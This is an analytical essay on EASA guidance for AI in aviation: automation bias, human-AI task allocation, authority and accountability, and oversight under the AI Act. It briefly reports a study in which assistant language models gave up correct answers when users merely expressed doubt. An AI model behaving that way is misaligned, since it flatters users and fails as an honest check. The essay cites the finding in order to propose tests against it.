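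A badly calibrated value may be worse than none. If the adviser displayed 99 and 90 per cent for the same two groups, it would overstate its reliability by 2 points in the first and 28 in the second. Engineers often summarise such gaps as the expected calibration error, an average weighted by the number of cases, which here is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 28 = 7.2 points. This average does not show that the value is most misleading in the cases where users most need a warning. Calibration on test data also holds only for similar conditions, so an applicant still needs the input monitor under EXP-05.

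People can sometimes use information about reliability. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots used a display that predicted aircraft movement but was only partly reliable. Knowing that the display was imperfect helped them calibrate their trust and divide their attention sensibly between the prediction and the raw data. In another experiment, the brightness of each source showed how reliable it was, and participants gave more weight to the reliable ones. A visual cue like this might suit a busy crew better than a percentage.

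### Automation bias in simulated flight

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated result in place of one's own checks. It can lead people to miss a problem that the automation failed to report, or to act on a wrong result despite evidence against it.

In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants performed a tracking task and managed fuel while automation monitored the engine instruments, and they had to step in whenever the automation missed a fault. They detected about 82 per cent of these failures when the automation's reliability kept changing, but only about a third when it was constant, apparently because consistency made them check less. According to Lee and See, later experiments with highly experienced pilots and with infrequent faults had the same result, whereas people with no other task detected almost all failures. Returning the engine monitoring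 to participants for ten minutes also substantially improved their detection of later failures.

In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick tested 25 airline pilots, who each flew a simulator alone. The pilots missed about 55 per cent of the automation failures. When a false message reported an engine fire, nearly all of them shut down the engine, although the other instruments did not support the message. Many later remembered supporting signs that had never appeared.

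Mosier and colleagues found in 2001 that automation bias persisted in professional crews even with a second pilot. Neither training about the bias nor prompts to verify automated information had any effect. This complicates EASA's aim of preventing over-reliance through training, although other kinds of training may work better. Lee and See cite research in which air traffic controllers' trust became more appropriate after training on how a decision aid's reliability varied with the situation. Learning where a particular system fails may be more useful than a general warning about automation bias.

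None of these results shows that pilots would do better without automation. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared students with and without an automated aid on a simulated flight task. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the ordinary instruments. But this comparison covers only events the aid missed, so it doesn't measure the benefit of the aid when it works.

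### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments dated from January 2020 to June 2023, and most did not involve aviation.

On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the people or the AI working alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were in decision-making tasks, which is the kind of work pilots and controllers do when an AI advises them. Displaying explanations or confidence values made no significant difference on average.

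How well people and AI performed together depended strongly on which was better at the task alone. The combination tended to beat both when people outperformed the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. With fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. People who know a subject well are presumably better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

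Experienced pilots and controllers may therefore gain more from AI than the typical participant in these experiments. But AI has improved a lot since 2023, and if an AI adviser becomes better than its users at a task, they could more easily worsen the results by overruling it at the wrong moments. An applicant would not notice this by comparing a crew using the assistant with a crew working alone, because the assistant could improve the crew's decisions even if the crew rejected much of its best advice. The trial would also need to record how well the crew would have done by following every recommendation.

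## Cooperation, collaboration and who holds authority

A Level 2 system can act, so a bad decision takes effect unless somebody stops it, whereas a pilot can ignore bad advice. EASA therefore asks the applicant to set out how the system and the end user divide the work, and holds the end user accountable for all of it. That accountability seems fair only if the end user can see what the system is doing and has time to stop it.

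### Two ways to share the work

Issue 02 separates cooperation (Level 2A) from collaboration (Level 2B) on four points.

| | Cooperation | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The end user's own | Common to both, and set in advance |
| Division of tasks | Follows a pattern set in advance | Can change in real time |
| Communication | Feedback on what the system decides and does | Two-way and essential |
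| Picture of the situation | Human and system need not share one | Human and system share one |

A system that configures the aircraft for landing cooperates, because it carries out the pilot's plan and reports each step. A virtual co-pilot collaborates, for example by pointing out that the weather at the destination is getting worse, proposing another airport, and taking over the radio while the pilot looks at the chart.

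EASA also distinguishes an allocation scheme from an allocation pattern. The scheme is every task the system could have, and the pattern is the set of tasks it has at a given moment. For example, a system that manages altitude might control speed, flaps, thrust and attitude during the initial climb, but only speed in the cruise. The scheme is fixed at both Level 2A and Level 2B, so a virtual co-pilot can take over the radio only if the designer gave it that ability. The pattern can change at both levels, but only as planned at Level 2A, whereas at Level 2B it can change in ways that nobody scheduled.

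At any given moment, a task can belong to the human or the system but not both, and each task should be "discrete and complete". Tasks are hard to divide this way when they affect each other. In one of EASA's examples, the pilot and the system descend the aircraft together. The system manages speed with the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot manages attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone. If the pilot lowers the nose, the aircraft speeds up. The system then reduces thrust or extends the airbrakes, which makes the descent steeper, so the pilot has to adjust the attitude again. Neither controls the descent, even though both are doing their own tasks properly.

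### How to classify a system

The AI level follows from this description of tasks. The steps in Issue 02 are roughly these:

1. List the end users, their roles and expertise, and whether they cooperate or collaborate with the system (Objective CO-01). For each of them, list the goals and high-level tasks that involve the system (CO-02).
2. Decide what belongs to the system (CO-03) and whether any part of it contains a trained model. If no part does, it has no AI level.
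3. Describe how people will use the system, including who does which task, the operating conditions, and what happens when it performs badly (CO-04).
4. Break the system's functions down and assign them to its parts (CO-06), then set aside whatever people or conventional parts do alone.
5. For each remaining high-level task, establish whether the system gathers information, analyses it, supports a decision, or decides and acts automatically.
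6. If it acts automatically, establish how much control the end user keeps.
7. Take the highest level that applies and justify it (CL-01).

EASA uses four terms for how much control the end user keeps. A Level 2A system is "directed", meaning that the end user can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. A Level 2B system is "supervised", meaning that the end user can still intervene in every action but the system takes some decisions in relative independence. A Level 3A system is "safeguarded", meaning that the end user can override selected decisions, after an alert, when safety or security requires it. A Level 3B system is "non-supervised" and has no end user to intervene.

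An ordinary autopilot is excluded at step 2 because engineers wrote its control laws and it contains no trained model. If a manufacturer replaced those laws with a neural network that flew the same way, the autopilot would be at Level 2A, because that level includes automatic execution of a course of action the user has chosen, such as climbing to 10,000 feet and levelling off. The AI level is therefore a poor guide to how much a system does by itself. For example, MCAS moved the stabiliser without a command from the pilots, but it would have had no AI level.

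The approach configurator is EASA's example of Level 2A, but it doesn't fully fit the definition. If it has to stop the flaps within a second because of a gust, the pilot can't cross-check that decision. An applicant could argue that it is enough for the pilot to reverse the action afterwards. A cleaner solution would be to give the gust protection to conventional software and leave the trained model with decisions that the pilot has time to check.

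A tool for resolving conflicts between aircraft can be at almost any level, depending on how controllers use it:

- If it only predicts which aircraft will come too close, it is at Level 1A.
- If it proposes a turn and the controller gives the instruction, it is at Level 1B.
- If it sends the instruction to the aircraft itself, and the controller can check and stop every message, it is at Level 2A.
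- If it also takes on some conflicts, leaves others to the controller and changes that division as traffic builds up, it is at Level 2B.
- If it works alone and alerts the controller only when something goes wrong, it is at Level 3A.

The trained model could be the same in all five cases. A developer who wants to move from a system that advises to one that acts might have to change very little software, but would need a new description of operations and much more evidence about people.

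The virtual co-pilot is EASA's example of Level 2B because it shares in decisions and can change how tasks are divided. An assistant that talked and was called a co-pilot, but only read checklists and tuned radios according to a fixed plan, would be at Level 2A or lower.

### Four meanings of authority

EASA's definition of authority covers the power to choose. In ordinary use, the word can also mean carrying out the choice, being able to override it, or having to answer for the result. The table applies all four meanings to the same systems.

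| System | Chooses | Acts | Can override | Answers for the result | AI level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autopilot | Pilot, by setting a target | Autopilot | Pilot | Pilot | None |
| Approach configurator with a trained model | System, within the pilot's plan | System | Pilot | Pilot | 2A |
| Conflict tool that advises | Controller | Controller, then flight crew | Controller | Controller | 1B |
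| Conflict tool that sends instructions | System | System, then flight crew | Controller | Controller | 2A |
| Virtual co-pilot | Pilot or system, depending on the task | Pilot or system | Pilot | Pilot | 2B |

As the AI level rises, the system takes over more of the decisions and actions from the human, but the human keeps the authority to override it and remains accountable.

At Level 2B, the end user has only "partial" authority but can override the system at any time. Distinguishing the authority to choose from the authority to override helps explain this, because only the first is partial. The distinction also shows why EASA and the European Cockpit Association are partly arguing about different things. The pilots' association wants humans to remain the only ones who choose, and EASA's assurance that the user can always override the system doesn't guarantee that.

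The human can also lose the power to choose without any formal change. Kairós Aeroespacial is developing FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. Ryan reports the company as saying that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". By that description, it is a Level 1B system. But if crews accepted such a system's top-ranked option 96 per cent of the time, as in the example of the thousand recommendations, the software would in effect be choosing on most flights.

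### Asking for a cross-check

Two people check certain decisions in today's cockpits and control rooms, partly to catch errors and partly so that the second person knows what the first is doing. Objective HF-04 applies the same practice to AI: a system that takes a decision needing validation under the operator's procedures should be able to request a cross-check from the end user. The request has to come early enough for the user to intervene, given how much there is to read and how critical the action is. It should also use a channel the user has free, such as a visual message when the pilot is listening to the radio. EASA wrote most of the teaming objectives for collaboration, but the means of compliance for HF-04 also refers to Level 2A, where the user should have the opportunity to double-check or veto any decision or action.

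Validation and veto have opposite results when the pilot doesn't respond. If the system proposes to lower the landing gear and the pilot is too busy to answer, the gear stays up if the system needs approval and comes down if the pilot only has a veto. EASA does not say what the system should do when nobody answers, so the applicant has to decide for each action which outcome is safer.

The value of a cross-check depends on how likely the person is to spot a mistake. If a system makes one wrong decision in 1,000 and pilots catch nine out of ten of them, one decision in 10,000 is an uncaught error. If pilots catch only two out of ten, the rate is one in 1,250, little better than the one in 1,000 with no check. Human colleagues can often catch more of each other's mistakes because they look at different instruments or remember different parts of the briefing. A pilot who sees only the system's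 summary has no independent grounds for disagreeing with it.

### Changing the division of tasks in flight

Under Objective HF-09, the system should be able to modify the task allocation pattern, accept a modification, or both. Today, an airline's procedures assign the roles of pilot flying and pilot monitoring. When one member of the team is a machine, EASA expects designers to define the roles during development. They should consider letting the division of tasks depend on the situation, letting the operator tailor it to its needs, and letting the system adjust it live.

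Live adjustments can be large (macro) or small (micro). In EASA's macro example, the pilot tells the system to handle communication for the rest of the flight. In its micro example, the pilot is talking on the radio and asks the system to carry out a check. The pilot starts the change in both cases. Because the objective uses "and/or", a system that accepted changes but never made any itself would apparently comply, and would leave the pilot with more authority.

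Handing over a task is riskier when the system initiates it. Suppose a virtual co-pilot is handling the radio, can no longer make out the controller's voice, and gives the task back while the pilot is running a checklist. If the pilot misses the handover message, nobody answers the controller's next call. Human pilots guard against this by saying "you have control" and "I have control". EASA rules out giving one task to both parties at once and wants both to stay in the loop when tasks move, but it has no explicit rule against leaving a task with neither. An applicant could require whoever has a task to keep it until the other confirms the transfer, though that won't work if the system has failed.

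A less obvious drawback of large adjustments is that they can make it harder for the pilot to know when to take a task back. A pilot who has handed over the radio for the rest of the flight can take it back at any time, but may stop listening to it and so miss another crew's report of severe turbulence ahead.

### Why EASA considers accountability unchanged

EASA acknowledges that Level 2 involves a "partial release of authority" to the system. It nevertheless considers accountability at Levels 1 and 2 to be the same as in current practice. The reasoning seems to be:

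1. The end user has full oversight of what the system decides and does.
2. The end user can override the system at any time.
3. A person who can see an action and stop it is accountable for letting it happen.
4. Pilots and controllers are already in this position with conventional automation.

The comparison with current practice has some force. A captain answers for the flight while the autopilot is engaged, and also answers for a co-pilot whose every movement the captain can't watch. Aviation accepts both arrangements. However, a captain can learn an autopilot's rules and has a fair idea of what a trained co-pilot will do. It is harder to learn a trained model's rules or predict its behaviour, particularly in conditions rare in its training data.

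Oversight and override depend on time, attention and knowledge. With the conflict tool that sends instructions, the controller might have ten seconds to veto each one. After that, the controller has to call the crew to cancel it, and the aircraft may already be turning. If the tool sends one instruction every 30 seconds and a proper check takes 12 seconds, checking takes up 40 per cent of the controller's time. At five instructions a minute, it takes up all of it. The veto button still works at that rate, but a controller who has other work to do cannot exercise "full oversight". Even a controller with plenty of time needs a way to tell a bad instruction from a good one that looks odd.

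### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that contains no machine learning. When two aircraft get dangerously close, their TCAS units coordinate and advise one crew to climb and the other to descend.

The controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the advice was to climb, but the crew followed the controller, who repeated the instruction. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the first TCAS advice to climb or descend.

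The controller had formal authority over both aircraft and could contact them by radio. But he was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, and was also handling a delayed flight to another airport. Maintenance work had degraded his conflict warning and the telephone system, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach him. His screen did not show what TCAS had advised. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio 13 seconds before the collision, and he did not respond.

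The Überlingen collision is usually described as a case of conflicting instructions, and it is also a case of a human overriding a machine and making things worse. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would very probably have missed each other. An override makes operations safer only when the person using it knows at least as much about the danger as the system does, and the controller knew less than TCAS did.

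Afterwards, the International Civil Aviation Organization made it clear that pilots should follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise. Under its procedures, once a crew departs from a clearance to follow TCAS, the controller is also no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from the others affected. So aviation already has a case in which a machine's advice takes priority over a controller's instruction, and the controller's accountability is suspended along with the authority. The pilots still fly the manoeuvre and may refuse it if it would endanger the aircraft, so accountability stays with a human but passes from the controller to them.

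Accountability also extended beyond the people at the controls. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four employees of Skyguide, the air traffic service provider, of negligent homicide, and some of them were managers. The controller's ability to oversee the traffic had depended on how the company staffed the room and planned the maintenance.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The F-16's ground-collision system, which Hobbs and Li discuss, is a harder case for the argument because it is most valuable when the pilot isn't supervising it. The system takes control only at the last moment, and the pilot can override it. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 dived faster than sound until the system recovered it. He had full authority to override the recovery but was in no condition to supervise it.

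The system has no AI level because it is conventional software, and a version with a trained model would be hard to classify. It would not meet the definition of Level 2A, because a pilot has no time to cross-check a manoeuvre that starts a second or two before it would be too late. Level 2B requires the user to monitor the system actively and share awareness of the situation with it, which an unconscious pilot can't do. Level 3A fits somewhat better, even though the pilot is sitting in the aircraft.

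That suggests the best defence of EASA's position, which is that a system arguably isn't at Level 2 if the user can't intervene in practice, so the claim about accountability doesn't cover it. EASA calls the ability to intervene in every decision or action a "strong prerequisite" for Level 2. But this defence makes classification much more demanding. An override button would no longer be enough to prove the level, and the applicant would have to show that people notice when to press it and have time to do so. EASA comes close to requiring this in its September 2026 conference paper. It states that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

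Accountability also differs from blame. A captain can be accountable for a flight, meaning they must explain what happened and put it right, without deserving punishment for an error that nobody could have caught. EU law on reporting safety incidents already reflects this distinction by protecting front-line staff from punishment for actions in keeping with their training and experience, except in cases such as gross negligence. EASA's claim is reasonable if it means that the captain still commands the aircraft, but not if it means that the captain is at fault for whatever the system did while the override was available.

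The EU has done less on compensation than it planned. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties and human oversight, the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive from its work programme in February 2025 and has not proposed a replacement. The directive would have adapted civil procedure to the difficulty of proving what an AI system did.

### Human oversight in the AI Act

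Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for automation bias, interpret the output correctly, reject or reverse it, and shut the system down. Article 14 applies to aircraft only indirectly, through aviation rules that have to take it into account.

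Most of these abilities have counterparts in Issue 02, such as the explainability objectives, the objective on over-reliance and the override at Level 2. The ability to stop the system is harder to apply in aviation. The Act describes a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. Halting may be enough for a machine on a factory floor, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so a safe stop requires a safe handover. If a pilot switches off a virtual co-pilot during an approach, for example, somebody must immediately take over whatever it was doing.

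Article 14 is less absolute than EASA's account of Level 2 because it does not assume that a person can intervene in every action. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, oversight measures must be commensurate with the risks and the system's level of autonomy, among other things. The Act also requires that the system's design allow effective oversight. If a controller can't check instructions as fast as the tool sends them, the obvious conclusion under Article 14 is that the provider designed the tool badly. Starting instead from the user's power to override makes it easy to blame the controller for not trying harder.

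Being alert to automation bias may do little to reduce it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a trial in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. This evidence is medical, but it agrees with Mosier and colleagues' finding that training professional flight crews about the bias made no difference.

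Article 26 of the Act requires an organisation that uses a system to assign oversight to competent, trained people with sufficient authority. This article is outside Chapter III, Section 2, the part of the Act that Article 108 carries over into aviation, so any equivalent duty on an airline or an air navigation service provider has to come from aviation's own rules on training and staffing. The Überlingen accident suggests that staffing is important to safety.

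### Oversight from a distance

EASA does not extend its claim about accountability to Level 3. Issue 02 says that guidance for that level will have to consider how the transfer of authority affects accountability. EASA has since taken up Level 3 in Proposed Issue 03, which it says opens the way to operations where the end user is "either remotely present, or not present". Its conference paper, published three months later, still lists who remains responsible under advanced automation as a question for authorities to ask applicants.

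At Level 3A, a remote user steps in after an alert and may then regain partial or full authority, depending on the planned operation and what has happened. Suppose one operator supervises 20 delivery drones, each drone raises an alert every two hours on average, and each alert takes three minutes to handle. The operator will average ten alerts an hour, which take up 30 minutes. But if a storm sets off eight alerts at once, the operator can't start on the last one for 21 minutes. The operator may also never learn of a failure that triggers no alert. Oversight at this level therefore depends heavily on the system's ability to detect its own problems, which is probably weakest in situations its designers did not foresee.

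Level 3B has no end user, so people can oversee the system only before and after an operation, or across many operations at once. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes a similar arrangement for air traffic control, in which experienced controllers such as supervisors continually test the AI's performance, look for errors that recur across sectors, and decide in which scenarios to use it. They need technical training as well as experience of control. Unlike the controller at the screen, they have time to find out whether the AI is systematically wrong, but they can't stop an individual bad instruction. The arrangement would also be useful at Level 2, because the sector controller wouldn't have to discover the system's weaknesses during a busy shift. At Level 3B, it could also make the organisation that chose where and when to use the system responsible for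 it.

### Is the machine a teammate?

Issue 02 predicts that AI-based systems "will soon become teammates". It also uses "situation representation" for the machine's equivalent of situation awareness, to avoid personifying AI. Some researchers would apply the same caution to the word "teammate".

Part of their case is about responsibility. A human co-pilot can lose a licence, give evidence to an inquiry or refuse to fly, and software cannot meaningfully do any of these things. Calling a virtual co-pilot a teammate suggests that it carries some of the responsibility, but EASA leaves all of it with the pilot. The idea of a shared goal is another difficulty. A human co-pilot wants to survive the flight, and will usually object if a plan that looked sensible on the ground has become dangerous. The "shared goal" of a Level 2B system is whatever its designers specified. Victoria Groom and Clifford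 Nass similarly argued in 2007 that robots lack qualities that people rely on in teammates, including humanlike mental models. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has long preferred to describe AI as a powerful tool under human control.

The word may also raise expectations. A captain might assume that a teammate would notice if the captain fell ill, because any human would. The European Cockpit Association raised a related concern about labels, telling Halldale that calling a system "AI" does not mean that less control or understanding is possible or necessary.

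One defence of the word "teammate" is that it describes how the machine ought to behave. Gary Klein and colleagues argued in 2004 that for automation to be a "team player", people must, among other things, be able to predict it, direct it and see what it is trying to do. Ordinary tools often fall short of that. In 1985, the autopilot of a China Airlines Boeing 747 compensated for an engine that had lost power, with little to alert the crew to how much it was correcting, whereas a good co-pilot would have told them. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered control.

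This is a good argument for the behaviour, but a weaker one for calling the system a teammate. Objectives HF-04 and HF-09 specify when the system should ask for a check and how tasks can be handed over, and they would work just as well without the word. Researchers could test whether the word does any harm by having two groups of crews fly with the same virtual co-pilot and the same planted errors, after training that called it a teammate for one group and a tool for the other. If the crews with a "teammate" let more errors through, manufacturers should keep the word out of their manuals.

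## Shared awareness, argument and speech between human and system

A pilot who takes the radio back from a virtual co-pilot needs to know what the controller has said in the meantime. To collaborate, pilot and system need to share many facts like this, and each must be able to signal that a plan is going wrong. In Issue 02, Objectives HF-01 to HF-08 cover these abilities, except HF-04, which covers cross-checks. HF-10 to HF-25 cover the speech, gestures and displays through which pilot and system communicate.

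### Situation awareness and its machine counterpart

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them. The human-factors engineer Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. A pilot on approach might read a speed of 170 knots, realise that this is too fast so close to landing, and expect to touch down too far along the runway.

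The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) quotes Endsley's definition of team situation awareness, under which each member needs the awareness that their own responsibilities require. The team has a problem if one member knows a fact that another needs but lacks. Shared situation awareness covers only what members need in common, such as which runway the aircraft will use.

EASA uses the term "situation representation" for the machine's counterpart to human situation awareness, and its definition follows Endsley's levels fairly closely. The system collects data on the environment, the technical systems and the end user, processes them, and extrapolates to the near future. Later objectives include cameras and voice analysis because the representation covers the end user's state. EASA doesn't use the term consistently, though, and under HF-03 it writes of the system modifying its "individual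 situation awareness".

Unlike EASA, which is cautious about personifying AI, *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) freely attributes situation awareness to AI agents. It argues that agents need cognitive architectures that correspond to human psychological processes so that people and machines can share compatible information. EASA asks for less, since its definition fits any software that gathers data and makes a forecast. This makes its objective easier to test, because an engineer can compare a representation with recorded facts but cannot easily check a claim that software is "aware".

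*Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025) lists shared awareness between people and AI among the areas that researchers have underexplored. In *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) write that the limited cognitive processes of autonomous systems further complicate shared awareness.

### Proxima

When EASA wrote Issue 02, it knew of no compelling Level 2 application outside research. The AI task force of its Scientific Committee, which EASA set up in 2022, therefore devised a hypothetical one called Proxima, a virtual co-pilot for large airliners flown by a single pilot. Proxima can configure the aircraft, enter the route in the flight management system, handle the radio, and identify and manage failures.

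In EASA's scenario, the pilot is flying from Paris to Frankfurt and descending through about 10,000 feet to land on runway 25R. The automatic flight control system fails, the autopilot disconnects, and the pilot decides to fly the rest of the approach by hand. Proxima monitors the aircraft and the pilot. Depending on what it detects, it can start a conversation, act on aircraft systems or call the controller.

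EASA presents Proxima as an example of Level 2B at its full potential. It is a long way from approval. A study for EASA concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, even leaving one pilot alone during the cruise could not be shown to be as safe as today's two-pilot operation. Issue 02 covers Proxima's tasks, interfaces and classification but doesn't apply the human-factors objectives to it, so the applications below are illustrations.

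### Building and sharing the picture

Under Objective HF-01, the system should be able to build its own situation representation. EASA wants the applicant to ensure that the system has the right data, covering a long enough period, for every possible division of tasks. The system also needs enough computing power to process the data in a time the user would accept. If Proxima might take over the radio halfway through the approach, it has to follow the radio from the start. Otherwise it would take over without information on which clearances the pilot had already accepted.

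Under Objective HF-02, the system should reinforce the user's own awareness. EASA expects it to monitor more parameters than a person can, but to pass on only what suits the phase of flight, the user's requests and the current task. For example, it might tell a pilot flying by hand that the aircraft's speed is gradually increasing.

Under Objective HF-03, the system should enable and support shared situation awareness. The means of compliance states that this shared awareness should reflect the end user's, and that the system should be able to modify its own awareness at the user's request. These instructions are awkward because the user may be wrong. Suppose the controller moves the flight from runway 25R to 25C while Proxima is handling the radio. The pilot, busy with the controls, misses the change and tells Proxima, "We're landing on 25R." If Proxima updates its representation as asked,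 the pilot and the system will share an incorrect picture of the situation.

The pilot may also be right. A pilot looking through the windscreen can see a vehicle on the runway that none of the aircraft's sensors detect, so the system has to take the user's corrections into account. A better design would store the cleared runway, with its source and time, separately from the runway the pilot intends to use. A difference between them would trigger a message such as "Cleared 25C, approach set for 25R". EASA describes something similar for Proxima, which should identify mismatches between its own information and what the pilot can see on the displays.

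This also affects how to test shared awareness. Endsley's best-known method is to freeze a simulator, blank the displays and ask the pilot questions about the flight. An applicant could ask the system the same questions and compare both sets of answers with the facts. If they agree on 18 of 20 questions but are right on only 15 of those 18, they share three errors that the 90 per cent agreement rate does not reveal.

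According to a note in Issue 02, the objectives in this part apply to collaboration, so HF-01 to HF-03 and HF-05 to HF-08 are in principle for Level 2B. mefby reports that Proposed Issue 03 keeps shared awareness as a mark of Level 2B. However, in a later objective on teamwork errors, EASA wants user trials at both Level 2A and Level 2B to show that the system's representation matches the user's awareness. The applicant for a Level 2A approach configurator would therefore have to test a representation that, going by the note, it did not have to build.

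### Proposing a better plan

Objective HF-05 concerns complex situations in normal operations. The system should be able to identify a suboptimal strategy, argue for a better one, and process and act on a rejection of its proposal. The objective addresses "cognitive tunnelling", in which a stressed person fixes on one solution and stops considering others. For example, a pilot might be so intent on a fuel-saving continuous descent that the aircraft arrives too high and too fast.

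The system should predict the outcome of the user's actions, compare it with its own solution, and present alternatives in terms such as time, workload and distance. Proxima could suggest asking the controller for ten extra miles, which at 200 knots would add three minutes and give the pilot time to slow down. The system should also make its reasons available. EASA refers here to Objective EXP-05, but in Issue 02 that objective covers monitoring the system's inputs, so the reference is presumably left over from an earlier numbering.

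Read literally, the means of compliance is that the system should propose an alternative whenever its solution differs from the user's. In a complex situation there will nearly always be some difference, so the system would become a nuisance, and each proposal would take attention that an overloaded pilot doesn't have. A sensible applicant would set a minimum benefit for proposals, larger than the model's usual error. For example, if Proxima's fuel predictions are typically wrong by 40 kilograms, it should not interrupt the pilot to propose a saving of 15 kilograms.

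EASA doesn't explain what acting on a rejection involves. At a minimum, the system should stop repeating the proposal and support the pilot's plan, for instance by calculating speeds for the original path. It could raise the matter again if the facts change.

### Diagnosing a failure

Under Objective HF-06, in complex situations during abnormal operations, the system should also identify the problem, share its root cause, describe a way to resolve it and state the operational consequences. After the autopilot failure, Proxima might report that the automatic flight control system has failed, that the pilot must fly by hand, and that an automatic landing is no longer possible. The loss of automatic landing matters most for the plan, because on a standard instrument approach the pilot must then see the runway or its lights by about 200 feet.

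Most of the means of compliance concerns the AI system's own condition, although the objective sounds as though it covers any failure on the aircraft. EASA wants the system to distinguish three states: it isn't working, it is working but its output is inappropriate, or it could work but its information is unreliable. In EASA's example, a system that gives spoken clearances to aircraft should detect that its transmitter has failed and nobody is receiving them. The second state is the hardest to detect because the wrong output may be the only symptom. Detecting it requires an independent source, such as a second sensor or a conventional calculation.

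Root causes are also hard to establish in flight. Investigators can spend months finding one, and a crew often needs to know only what still works. If the evidence fits two causes, displaying only one would be worse than listing the symptoms. A corollary of HF-06 is that the system should process and act on the user's arguments, because the pilot may have smelt smoke or felt a vibration that the software did not detect.

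### Defending a position without winning every argument

Under Objective HF-08, the system should propose alternative solutions and support its positions. EASA describes two ways of collaborating. The human and the system can work towards an agreement together, or they can work separately and then compare results. The second way takes longer but is better at catching errors, because the pilot chooses an airport before seeing which one Proxima recommends.

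EASA also wants the system to select the information for its argument. This selection needs a limit, because a system that chose only favourable facts could persuade the user to accept a poor proposal. Objective ET-02 rules out both over-reliance and manipulation of the end user's behaviour. The simplest safeguard is to require every proposal to include the strongest fact against it. For example, a pilot who is told "Ten extra miles: three minutes longer, but the storm will be closer" has the information needed to disagree.

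A system can also have the opposite fault of giving in too easily. Sharma and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models trained as assistants often abandoned correct answers when the user merely expressed doubt. A virtual co-pilot that did this would satisfy the corollary on rejections but be useless as a check. An applicant could test for this in a simulator by having the pilot object with and without new information. The system should keep its assessment if the pilot says only "I don't think so", though the pilot still decides, and change it if the pilot says "The tower has just reported the runway dry".

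### Speech, gesture and switching between them

Each interface objective applies only if the system uses the relevant mode of interaction. A system with no speech or gesture interface does not have to meet HF-10 to HF-23.

| Mode | Objectives | What the system should do | Possible use with Proxima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural speech | HF-10 to HF-15 | Acknowledge the user's intention, detect and repair misunderstandings, stay out of other conversations, and provide information on its limits | The pilot asks for a longer approach, and the screen shows the request before Proxima transmits it |
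| Procedural speech | HF-16 | Use a fixed syntax that people can easily learn and apply | "Speed, one six zero, confirm" |
| Gesture | HF-17 to HF-20 | Use intuitive gestures, ignore unintended ones, recognise the intention and acknowledge it | The pilot points up for a climb and down for a descent |
| Several modes | HF-21 to HF-25 | Allow the user to switch speech off, measure how well the dialogue is going, and change or combine modes | Text replaces speech while the pilot talks to the controller |

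EASA separates misunderstanding from misinterpretation. In a misunderstanding, the listener doesn't get the literal message, for instance because radio noise covers the number in "reduce to 160 knots". In a misinterpretation, the listener hears every word but takes the wrong meaning. For example, Proxima might say "gear down at four miles" as a proposal, and the pilot might take it as a report of what Proxima is about to do.

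The system should detect both from what the user does next: an unexpected reply or control input, the same request several times in a row, or a correction soon afterwards. But a pilot who has understood and disagrees will behave in much the same way. EASA's remedies include repeating the message with more emphasis and increasing the volume, which would infuriate a pilot who has just disagreed. A short question, such as "Keep the gear up?", would distinguish disagreement from misunderstanding.

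HF-14 covers conversational etiquette. The system should take turns, keep quiet when the user asks, and recognise phrases that end a conversation, but it may interrupt with a higher-priority message. HF-15 addresses people's tendency to expect too much of a machine that talks like a person.

Procedural speech resembles radio phraseology, with a parameter, a value, any qualifier and a clear acknowledgement. It leaves less room for interpretation, but the user has to remember the commands, which is harder under stress.

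EASA says gestures shouldn't be required when one or both hands are busy, which rules them out for much of Proxima's scenario. There is also a trade-off between HF-18 and HF-19, because the stricter the system is in ignoring unintended movements, the more intended ones it will miss. Feedback should avoid red, which cockpits reserve for warnings.

Switching modes matters most when speech fails. EASA does not consider a mute button sufficient, because the information still has to reach the user another way. The system should announce that it is suspending speech, confirm that the alternative works, and offer a way back to speech. Issue 02 seems to contradict itself on what that alternative can be. According to the text on HF-21, procedural speech is not an alternative to natural speech in noise or when stress changes the user's voice. Yet the means of compliance for HF-23 is to change from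 natural to procedural speech when performance degrades. These can both be right if HF-21 is about sound and HF-23 is about ambiguity. Even in noise, however, software can recognise one of 50 permitted commands more easily than unrestricted English.

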